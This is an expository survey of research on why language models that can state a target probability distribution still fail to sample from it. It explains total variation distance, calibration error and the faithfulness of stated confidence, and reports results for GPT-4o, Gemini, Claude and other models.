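# The gap between stating a probability distribution and sampling from it in language models

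## What it means to state a distribution and to sample from it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, and surrounding software picks one. People ask models to state a probability distribution, which is a set of possible outcomes with the chance of each, or to sample from it by producing random outcomes that follow those chances. Many models state a distribution correctly but still produce outcomes that do not follow it.

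In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a target distribution of 70% "A" and 30% "B". When they asked for the distribution in a single call, the model returned 0.70 and 0.30. When they asked for one answer per call and made 200 separate calls, the model returned "A" every time. Each answer is acceptable on its own, since "A" is a permitted outcome and the more likely one. The error shows only across the series, because a sampler that followed the target would produce 200 "A"s in a row about once in 10³¹ attempts.

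Faithful draws matter to social scientists who ask a model the same survey question many times and treat each answer as one simulated respondent. If the model always gives the majority answer, minority views are missing from the results. Faithful draws also matter for agents, which are programs in which a model chooses actions. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a security patrol that must inspect one of four servers at random. If the patrol favors some servers over others, an attacker can work out which one to hit.

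### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The network reads the prompt and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of token *i* is e^(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the raw score and *T* is a setting called temperature. The decoder, which is ordinary software outside the network, then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete.

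The decoder draws with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random, so the network doesn't need to produce randomness itself. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that this step is fully deterministic once the model, the prompt, the settings, the numerical environment and the state of the generator are fixed. If the network assigns 0.70 to "A" and 0.30 to "B", the decoder can take a random number between 0 and 1 and output "A" whenever the number is below 0.70. If the network assigns 0.9999 to "A", the decoder will output "A" on practically every call, even when the generator works perfectly.

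Jang and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of calibration, not randomness, because the decoder sampled correctly from the wrong probabilities. The error is sometimes visible before any draw. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model assigned heads a probability of 0.678.

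Temperature changes the probabilities the decoder samples from. If a network's scores give two tokens a 70/30 split at temperature 1, the same scores give about 84/16 at temperature 0.5 and about 60/40 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder picks the more probable token every time. Even a model with perfect probabilities therefore samples faithfully only at temperature 1, and an experiment's results depend partly on its temperature setting. Changing the temperature can't correct every error, because it never changes which of two tokens is more probable, so no temperature would make Qwen favor tails over heads.

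A model's probabilities come from two phases of training. Developers first train a network only to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a base model. Where the same opening has several continuations in the training text, the network does best by matching their relative frequencies, so this phase rewards something close to faithful sampling. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or automatic rewards. Preferences and rewards usually grade answers one at a time. If "A" earns even a slightly better grade than "B", a model gets the most reward by always answering "A", and Jang and colleagues argue that rewards of this kind select for collapse onto one answer. This mechanism is plausible, and comparing base models with their post-trained versions can test it.

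### Three ways of getting a distribution out of a model

An answer can take many forms. "A", "A." and "I choose A" are different strings of tokens, but they state the same outcome. What matters for sampling is the outcome distribution: the probability that the model gives each answer to a fixed prompt, over all the ways of wording that answer. Arabi and colleagues write it as

π(x) = Σ P(y), summed over every response *y* that states outcome *x*,

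where P(y) is the probability of the whole response. A rule called a parser decides which outcome a response states. Some responses state none, for instance a number outside the permitted range, and researchers have to decide whether to count these as errors or to set them aside. Arabi and colleagues leave them out when they score a model and report their rate separately.

Researchers can estimate the outcome distribution directly by sending the same prompt many times in independent calls, where no call includes answers from the others, and measuring how often each answer occurs. This works with any model that has a public interface, but the estimate is imprecise. Even 200 calls without a "B" are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true "B" rate of about 1.5%.

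When the model answers immediately with a single token, the token probabilities give the same information without any sampling. They are less useful for longer answers. Gu, De and colleagues note that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probabilities at that position do not separate the two actions. Written reasoning makes the problem worse. Suppose a model first writes an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9, then answers "A" if the digit is below 7. If each digit is equally likely, the outcome distribution is exactly 70/30, yet the final answer has a token probability near 1 on each run because the digit has already determined it. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) let models reason before answering, so they count answers from independent calls instead of using token probabilities.

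In a one-call list, the model writes many draws in a single response. It computes each entry from text that includes the earlier ones, so it can adjust later entries to get the proportions right, for example by adding three "B"s after seven "A"s. A list can therefore have the right frequencies without any randomness. Jang and colleagues collected ten 20-entry lists from GPT-4o for each of five targets and found that the entries came in nearly the same order every time, with rank correlations between lists of 0.97 to 1.00. For a fair coin, the model alternated heads and tails. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations that relied on lists because they could not separate the dependence between entries from the ability to make a fresh draw.

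The remaining method is to ask the model for the probabilities themselves, which it writes out as a stated distribution, often in JSON. In such an answer, "A: 70%" means that "A" should occur 70% of the time. This differs from verbalized confidence, which is a model's claim about how likely its own answer is to be correct. How much knowledge a stated distribution shows depends on where the target comes from. If the prompt already gives the figures 70% and 30%, a correct statement shows little more than that the model can repeat them. But if the prompt asks how American Democrats answered a particular survey question, the model has to supply the figures from what it learned in training.

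### Measuring the distance from the target

Most of the studies measure error by total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. If a model always answers "A" when the target is 70/30 in favor of "A", the TV is ½ (|1.00 − 0.70| + |0.00 − 0.30|) = 0.30. With two outcomes, TV is the difference in the frequency of either one. With more, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

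When a model always gives the same answer, its TV equals one minus the target probability of that answer. Always giving the most likely answer therefore scores 0.30 against 70/30, 0.80 against five equally likely options, and 0.05 against 95/5, so a low TV on a lopsided target is no evidence that a model can sample. TV also ranks some useless procedures above others. A program that ignored the prompt and flipped a fair coin would score 0.20 on the 70/30 task, better than GPT-4o did.

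Because of chance, even a perfect sampler, one that draws exactly from the target, will rarely produce exactly 140 "A"s and 60 "B"s in 200 draws. Its average TV is about 0.026. This error grows with the number of possible outcomes and shrinks with the number of draws. With 200 draws, it is about 0.056 for five equally likely options and about 0.27 for the whole numbers from 1 to 100, where each number comes up twice on average but the counts vary widely. A perfect sampler of numbers from 1 to 100 would therefore have almost the same raw TV as the model that never outputs "B".

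For this reason, Arabi and colleagues report excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the average TV that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws, estimated by simulation. A value of 0 means that the model does as well as a perfect sampler. For the 70/30 example, excess TV is 0.30 − 0.026, or roughly 0.27. This slightly understates the error of a model that always answers "A", because its answers have no scatter to subtract and its true distance from the target is the full 0.30. The adjustment hardly matters with few outcomes and hundreds of draws, where raw TV can be read directly, but it can change the conclusion with short lists or many outcomes.

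### Early studies and the names of the gap

In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) treated language models as samplers and distinguished between repeated draws from a fixed prompt and lists in which each entry depends on the previous one. They tested Meta's LLaMA base models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model further trained on instructions. The models had to produce numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and sentences from a toy grammar whose rules had fixed probabilities. For the repeated draws, the researchers read the probability of every candidate answer from the model. Only the two largest models had an error under a tenth of that of a randomly chosen distribution, and only on the number task with at least one example number in the prompt.

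Separate draws generally did better than lists in that study, but Jang and colleagues later found the reverse with GPT-4o. Differences in models and prompts may explain the conflicting results, since the 2023 experiments used mostly base models and usually put example draws in the prompt, while GPT-4o is a heavily post-trained assistant.

In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared recognizing a distribution with sampling from it. They gave five models everyday descriptions, such as 100 rolls of a die or a shop with one customer every ten minutes on average, and asked for 100 values. When also asked which distribution the values should follow, most of the models named it correctly more than 80% of the time. Their lists mostly failed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether a set of values fits a distribution. When asked for "0" with a probability of 30% and "1"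 with a probability of 70%, GPT-4 produced lists that passed in 30% of trials, while lists from GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 never passed. When asked to write Python code that would draw the values, GPT-4 got it right every time. The main experiments used lists generated in a single call, so they show a weakness in composing a plausible sequence and provide little evidence about independent calls.

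In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) called this discrepancy the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". They measured the average total variation (TV) distance between a model's output and the real answers of human groups, first when the model listed 30 answers in one call, then when it stated a distribution. The gap is the first distance divided by the second, minus one. For GPT-4 the distances were 0.278 and 0.229, a gap of about 21%.

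Part of the 21% gap may come from the shortness of the lists, since even a perfect sampler limited to 30 draws would have shown an average TV of 0.115 on the same data. The gap is also much larger if simulation is measured by token probabilities instead of lists. GPT-4's token probabilities were at a distance of 0.550 from the human answers, which gives a gap of 140% under the same formula.

Later papers used other names. Xiao and colleagues described a "knowledge–sampling gap" in coin flips. Gu, De and colleagues borrowed "knowing-doing gap" from research on agents, where it refers to models that work out a good action and then fail to take it. They propose that an inability to sample may be one cause of that wider problem. Jang and colleagues call their version the "KNOWS/DOES split", and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "knowledge-behavior gap" in *Large Language Model Failures from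 Hallucination to Homogenization*. The comparisons behind these names differ, even though the names sound interchangeable.

| Name | Source | Evidence of knowledge | Evidence of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-to-simulation gap | Meister and colleagues | Stated distribution of a group's survey answers | One-call list of 30 answers |
| Knowledge–sampling gap | Xiao and colleagues | Yes-or-no judgments on whether 100 flips fit a given coin | Independent calls |
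| Knowing-doing gap | Gu, De and colleagues | Written reasoning about the target | Independent calls |
| KNOWS/DOES split | Jang and colleagues | Stated distribution, or a one-call list | Independent calls |
| Knowledge-behavior gap | Hu and colleagues | Restating the bias of a coin | Token probabilities |

In two of these rows, Meister and colleagues treat the one-call list as simulation, because a practitioner could use the entries as simulated respondents, while Jang and colleagues treat it as knowledge, because the model lays out the right proportions without making fresh draws. Jang and colleagues' evidence about the fixed order of the entries favors the second reading, at least for GPT-4o. It also means that a good score on lists is not evidence against the gap, and that a figure for the gap's size has no clear meaning without knowing which two methods it compares.

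## How the gap differs from calibration of stated confidence

When a model writes "70%", a researcher can compare the figure with three things. The first is how many of the answers the model marked "70%" were correct. The second is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The third applies when the prompt sets the 70% as a target, as in the "A" and "B" task, and is how often the model produces the option assigned 70%. Published work uses "confidence" and "calibration" for all three, but a model can do well on any one of them and badly on the other two.

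### One weather forecast under each comparison

Suppose a model is given pressure and cloud measurements each morning and answers "rain" or "dry", along with the probability that its answer is correct. On 100 mornings with identical measurements, it answers "rain, 70%", and rain falls on 70 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense on these mornings, because its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct.

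Suppose a researcher sends a model the same prompt about one morning's weather in 100 independent calls, and it answers "rain, 70%" every time. Its stated confidence is 70%, but it predicts rain in 100% of the calls, a difference of 30 percentage points. Researchers who study how stated confidence relates to the spread of a model's answers call this relation faithfulness, because they treat the spread as the model's real uncertainty, which its words should reflect.

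Finally, the researcher asks the model to simulate the weather instead of predicting it, answering "rain" with 70% probability and "dry" with 30%. If the model again answers "rain" on all 100 calls, the TV is 0.30, the same error that GPT-4o made with "A" and "B".

| Comparison | Figures compared | What the researcher needs | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Stated confidence and share of correct answers | Many questions with known answers | 70% and 70% |
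| Faithfulness | Stated confidence and how often the same answer returns | Repeated calls on one question | 70% and 100% |
| Sampling | Target distribution and frequencies of the outputs | Repeated calls and a target | 70/30 and 100/0 |

The forecaster used no randomness. Its calibration required only the frequency of rain after such mornings, which a printed table could supply. Conversely, another model might sample correctly when given the simulation prompt, answering "rain" on 70% of calls and "dry" on 30%, yet be miscalibrated, attaching "95%" to forecasts that come true 70% of the time.

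A model could satisfy all three comparisons by answering "rain, 70%" on 70% of calls and "dry, 30%" on the rest. Its "rain" answers would be correct 70% of the time and its "dry" answers 30% of the time, matching the stated confidence. But overall it would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while a model that always answers "rain" would be right 70% of the time. Variation lowers accuracy on questions with a correct answer, so a developer who rewards correct answers has a reason to train it away, even though simulating a population requires it.

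### Expected calibration error beside total variation distance

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, for example all answers between 60% and 70%, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where the sum runs over the bins *b*, n_b is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and conf(b) is their average stated confidence. If a model marks 100 answers "70%" and gets 70 right, then marks another 100 "90%" and gets 60 right, its ECE is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.15.

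Within a bin of answers with similar stated confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) term |acc(b) − conf(b)| equals the total variation distance (TV) between the stated and actual shares of correct and wrong answers. But ECE scores answers to many questions as correct or wrong, which requires an answer key, while TV can compare the outputs for a single prompt with a target distribution without one. A simulated coin flip has no correct answer, so ECE isn't defined for it.

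Like TV, ECE can give a good score to a useless procedure. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence in every one has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

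Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, applied both measures to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developer trained to forecast news events. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. Its stated confidence was nearly accurate below 50%. The ECE was 0.093 and the AUROC 0.758, so the model ranked its forecasts fairly well but was overconfident in those it rated more likely.

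### What research on stated confidence has found

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then judge the probability that the answer was true, which they called P(True). P(True) comes from token probabilities, unlike verbalized confidence, which the model writes out. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

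Two other early studies examined confidence that models write out. According to the literature review in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation to add calibrated statements such as "61%" or "medium confidence" to its arithmetic answers. They used the model's average accuracy on problems of the same type as the training signal. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence in words that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. This suggested that post-training might damage the token probabilities but leave usable information that a prompt could bring out.

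Other comparisons gave different results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites Ni and colleagues (2024), who found that token probabilities worked better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that agreement among repeated answers worked better than stated confidence. It also shows that which approach performs better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

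In the largest recent comparison among these works, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They measured confidence in four ways: the token probabilities of the options, the share of ten repeated answers that agreed, hedging phrases such as "probably", and written percentages. Token probabilities had the lowest calibration error, followed by agreement, hedges and percentages. The percentages clustered on multiples of five. Confidence from hedges and percentages was sometimes below 25% for the chosen answer, although a model picking the likeliest of four options should give it at least 25%.

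Terranova and colleagues also found that training base models to follow instructions worsened the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement between answers, but improved the calibration of hedges and percentages. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' result, although the improvement wasn't large enough to put written percentages ahead in these models. The format of the questions also matters. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537, though both values are very poor.

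Most errors in stated confidence are overestimates. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models with varied prompts and found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

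It is hard to tell from developers' reports whether the strongest commercial models do better. The GPT-4 report of 2023 included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration measurements in the reports on major models released since, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Stated confidence against repeated answers

Yona and colleagues dropped the answer key and compared a model's words with its own other answers. They asked a factual question, took the model's reply, and sampled 20 more replies to the same question. The model's confidence in the first reply was one minus the share of the new replies that contradicted it. A second model, Gemini Ultra, scored how decisive the first reply sounded, from 0 to 1, on its wording alone. Faithfulness was then

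1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

They averaged this score evenly over all levels of confidence so that questions with unanimous answers would not dominate. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its confidence is on average about 0.5 lower than its wording implies.

The five models, three from Google's Gemini family plus OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. They answered decisively even when they gave different answers to the same question on repeated attempts. When instructed to hedge if uncertain, the models reached a best score of 0.70, by Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets, but most scores stayed below 0.60. The models did hedge, but often on answers that they gave consistently.

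*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. When models were not told to express uncertainty, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own certainty improved faithfulness by up to 61%. The paper also tested three methods designed to improve calibration against the facts, and two of them made faithfulness much worse. GPT-4o mini's score on one dataset fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and to 0.21 with the other. Faithfulness and calibration therefore differ in practice as well as in definition, and trying to improve one can worsen the other.

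Liu and colleagues report that they obtained the repeated replies in *MetaFaith* by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of drawing at random. Agreement among such replies may differ from agreement across independent calls, which weakens the link from *MetaFaith* to sampling.

Language models use hedges consistently to some extent within a single kind of task, but mostly not across tasks. If a model's "perhaps" always went with answers that it repeats 80% of the time, a user could learn to read it, even if the model used the word in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the consistency of the answers that contained it, then used that average to predict the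 consistency of new answers with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 within the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all corresponded to nearly the same level of consistency, so they conveyed little.

Models that reason at length before answering raise a further problem, because their reasoning may differ between runs. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) restarted the reasoning from the same intermediate point ten times and counted how often the next step agreed with the original. For whole chains of reasoning, the correlation between this consistency and the decisiveness of the wording was only 0.10. When they estimated confidence from token probabilities instead, the correlation was 0.63. Whether a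 model's wording is judged faithful to its confidence can therefore depend on how that confidence is estimated.

These studies score wording, while Sarfati and colleagues looked at written probabilities. They ran their forecasting model ten times on each of 296 questions, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. As the temperature rose, the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell steadily from 66% to 30%, but average stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6.

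That result also shows a problem with using faithfulness as a standard. How often a model repeats an answer depends on the sampling temperature as well as the network, so a stated "50%" can match the repeat rate at one temperature and miss it at another. When researchers measure the repeat rate as the share of runs that give the most common answer, using few runs also biases it upward. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will on average make up about 62% of ten runs.

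Perfect faithfulness would not show that a model can sample from a target distribution. A model that always answers "A" and reports that it is 100% certain to answer "A" describes its own behavior correctly, but it still fails to match a 70/30 target. A single percentage also does not describe the model's remaining answers. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* that models struggle to summarize their whole range of answers unless they first sample some and read them.

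### Whether "miscalibration" should cover all of these failures

Hu and colleagues propose to treat a wide range of model failures as forms of miscalibration. Their common question is which distribution a model produces and which one it should match. They distinguish four types:

| Type | What they assess | What it should match | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution given explicitly | Choosing "7" too often as a random number from 1 to 10 |
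| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether such claims are correct | Stating with confidence that "strawberry" has two Rs |
| Distributional | The range of valid outputs | A reference distribution, such as human responses | Giving every Black character the same slang |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own competence | Its actual success | Spending a thousand tokens of reasoning on 2 + 3 |

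In this scheme, ordinary calibration is semantic, and failing to follow a 70/30 prompt is a probabilistic failure. Failing to reproduce a human population's answers is a distributional failure, because the target must come from data outside the prompt. Missing knowledge can therefore explain a distributional failure but not a failure to follow figures in the prompt.

However, the scheme has no clear place for faithfulness, because none of its four targets is the model's own pattern of answers. The metacognitive type comes closest, but it concerns whether the model succeeds, and a model can perfectly predict its own answers even when they are repeatedly wrong.

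Using "calibration" for both problems also conflicts with the formal definition that Hu and colleagues give. They define perfect calibration as Pr(C = 1 | S = t) = t, where S is the stated confidence and C equals 1 when the answer is correct. For example, 70% of the answers with a stated confidence of 70% must be correct. The definition doesn't involve repeated sampling, and it can't apply to a simulated coin flip, where neither heads nor tails is correct. "Probabilistic miscalibration" is therefore not miscalibration under this definition. Jang and colleagues describe GPT-4o's failure as one of calibration too, but they use the word in a different sense, for a mismatch between the model's output probabilities and the target.

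Hu and colleagues argue that in all four types the model cannot represent its own uncertainty accurately. They anticipate the objection that the types are separate problems with separate causes, and reply that separate remedies are only partial fixes. For example, retrieving documents may reduce false claims, but it leaves the model's confidence as unreliable as before. They add that the types overlap, that the framework is a tool for diagnosis and not a theory of causes, and that no single solution need fix everything.

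The reply works better for false claims than for sampling. GPT-4o stated the 70/30 target distribution correctly but failed when it had to produce outcomes. Training results are also evidence against a single underlying quantity. Instruction training moved the calibration of written confidence and of repeated answers in opposite directions in Terranova and colleagues' models, and two calibration methods harmed faithfulness in *MetaFaith*. The broad term is a useful reminder to ask what a model's probabilities should match, but as a name for a measured property it is more confusing than helpful unless the writer also states which two quantities are being compared.

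### Confidence results as evidence about sampling

Hu and colleagues confuse calibration with the ability to sample from a requested distribution. They write that base models are often well calibrated, in that their token probabilities reflect real uncertainty about what comes next, and they cite the GPT-4 report. The calibration curves in that report compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. These curves have some bearing on sampling because, when the answer is a single token, its probability is both the model's confidence and, at temperature 1, how often the decoder will choose it. A calibrated base model will therefore vary its answers to hard exam questions. But exam questions contain no instruction to answer "A" 70% of the time, so the curves don't show whether a base model would follow one. Finding out requires measuring token probabilities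 directly on tasks involving coins, urns and the like.

Confusion also arises when researchers call the repeat rate itself "confidence". *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) derives confidence from the spread of repeated answers, usually 20 per question, and explains that this measures the stability of the answer. A reader who misses the explanation could mistake the results for confidence the models stated. By the paper's definition, GPT-4o was completely confident of "A" in the 70/30 task, although it had stated a probability of 0.70 for "A".

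Researchers also use the repeat rate as a substitute for correctness when they have no answer key. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a model's confidence to match the frequency of its answers, on the argument that this frequency approximates the chance of being right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a similar substitute but cautions that agreement between answers is not a probability of correctness, even though the two tend to rise together. Agreement and correctness can differ greatly when a question has several correct answers, which *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) examines. If a model asked to name a planet gives each of the eight equally often, each answer appears only 12.5% of the time, but all of them are correct.

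A test can call a model repeatedly and still measure calibration rather than sampling. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model predicts its success on a question and then answers the question many times. The researcher compares the prediction with the share of correct answers, so a model that predicts 100% and gives the same correct answer every time gets a perfect score. The label "faithfulness" can also mislead. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), it means agreement between expressed confidence and correctness, which is the comparison Yona and colleagues introduced the term to avoid.

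## Tests in which the prompt gives the distribution

When the prompt gives the target distribution, a model's failure to match it over many independent calls can't be due to not knowing the figures. Several studies also check whether the model understood the target, though some of these checks are much weaker evidence than others of what the model knows. The sampling failures are large and occur in nearly every model tested.

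### GPT-4o on seven simple targets

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o seven target distributions and made 200 independent calls for each at temperature 1. For the 70/30 target, the model answered "A" all 200 times.

| Target distribution | Share of the most common answer | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Always "5" | 100% | 0.00 |
| "A" 70%, "B" 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| "5" 70%, "4" 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| "1" 50%, "5" 50%, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
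| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | 98% | 0.48 |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | 100% | 0.60 |
| The numbers 1 to 5, equally likely | 94% | 0.74 |

GPT-4o matched the first target exactly, but that target requires no variation. On each of the others, it gave the same answer in at least 94% of calls. On the target split between "1" and "5", it never answered 2, 3 or 4, as instructed, but it also never answered 5.

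GPT-4o also answered "A" in all 200 calls when the prompt contained no distribution, so its answers to the 70/30 prompt could have reflected a default preference for "A". Jang and colleagues tested this by swapping the figures, giving "A" 30% and "B" 70%. GPT-4o then answered "B" in all 200 calls. The figures did affect its answers, but it gave the more probable one every time instead of varying them to match the percentages.

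Targets described in words produced similar results. When the researchers asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely, GPT-4o answered "42" in 78% of calls. For numbers from 1 to 10, it answered "7" in 97% of calls. Hu and colleagues report just over 60% for the same model, so the exact share probably depends on the wording or the model version. When the prompt banned 42, GPT-4o never gave it but answered "37" in 52% of calls, so the bias isn't tied to one particular number.

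Jang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could state the distributions it failed to sample, using a second set of five targets: a fair coin, the 70/30 target, a uniform distribution over the numbers 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options. The model's draws had an average TV of 0.52. When the model wrote the probabilities as JSON in a single call, the TV was between 0.01 and 0.045.

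Those small errors come from an extra step, in which the researchers used NumPy, a numerical library for Python, to take 200 draws from each stated distribution. They then measured how far the draws, rather than the stated probabilities, were from the target. With 200 draws, even a perfect sampler would average a TV of 0.026 to 0.056 on these five targets, and every measured error was below the average for its target. GPT-4o's stated distributions may therefore have been exactly right.

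### Tests on newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the sampling test on the second set of targets with five other models. The table shows the TV of each model's draws, with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Target | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0.743 | 0.295 | 0.800 | 0.735 | 0.600 | 0.630 |
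| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.195 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.055 | 0.455 |
| 70/30 | 0.300 | 0.130 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.295 | 0.300 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.600 | 0.320 | 0.220 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.490 | 0.365 |

All five models had a lower average error than GPT-4o. Their averages ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. However, 21 of their 25 results were above 0.20, which Jang and colleagues count as failure. The models also collapsed completely onto one answer less often. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B gave both answers for the 70/30 target, though in the wrong proportions.

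Gemini 3 Flash did well on the fair coin. In 200 flips, a perfect sampler would miss by at least 0.055 about one time in seven, so this result is compatible with fair flips. But the same model gave nearly the same answer every time on the 70/30 target. It may default to something close to 50/50 when nothing favors either side. To show that a model can control its probabilities, a test has to change the target and find that the frequencies change with it.

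The researchers did not collect JSON probabilities from the five other models. Their evidence that these models knew the targets comes from lists of 20 entries, each written in a single call, which all had a TV of 0.05 or less. This is weaker evidence than a written distribution because a model can get such a list right by counting its earlier entries.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* covers more models and distributions but tests only sampling. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 target distributions each, with 1,000 independent calls per target. The targets ranged from a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time to continuous distributions in which extreme values are fairly common. Ten of the 11 models failed every target at the 1% significance level. To pass on the coin, a model only had to produce the likelier side in about 66% to 74% of calls.

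Gu, De and colleagues found similar failures in Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which reasoned in writing before answering. They asked the models for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal chances, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, or a draw from a standard bell curve. They calculated a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much. The largest p-value across the four models tested was about 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3 Pro on the bell curve.

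A tiny p-value shows that the error is real but doesn't measure its size. With about 1,000 draws, even a coin that lands heads 55% of the time would usually fail such a test. The size of the error is clearer in the researchers' server-patrol test, in which the prompt told a model to inspect each of four servers, A to D, with equal probability. Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70.0% of the time and server B 29.7%, and almost never chose A or D.

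An attacker who has watched the patrol will attack the server it inspects least often. If *p* is that server's share of inspections, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Inspecting every server equally often limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. The attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models could identify equal inspection as the best strategy but did not carry it out.

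Some of the bias depends on the order of the options. When Gu, De and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", models favored "up". When they reordered the list to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favored "left" and "right". A preference for certain words can't explain this change, since both lists contain the same words.

### A wider benchmark of sampling

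*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests sampling on 448 problems. In some, the prompt names a distribution and its parameters, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18. In others, the model has to work out the distribution from a short program or a story. In one story, an engineer inspects six components, each with its own chance of failure, and the model has to give one possible number of failures. The benchmark also includes shuffling short lists and simulating computer systems with unpredictable timing.

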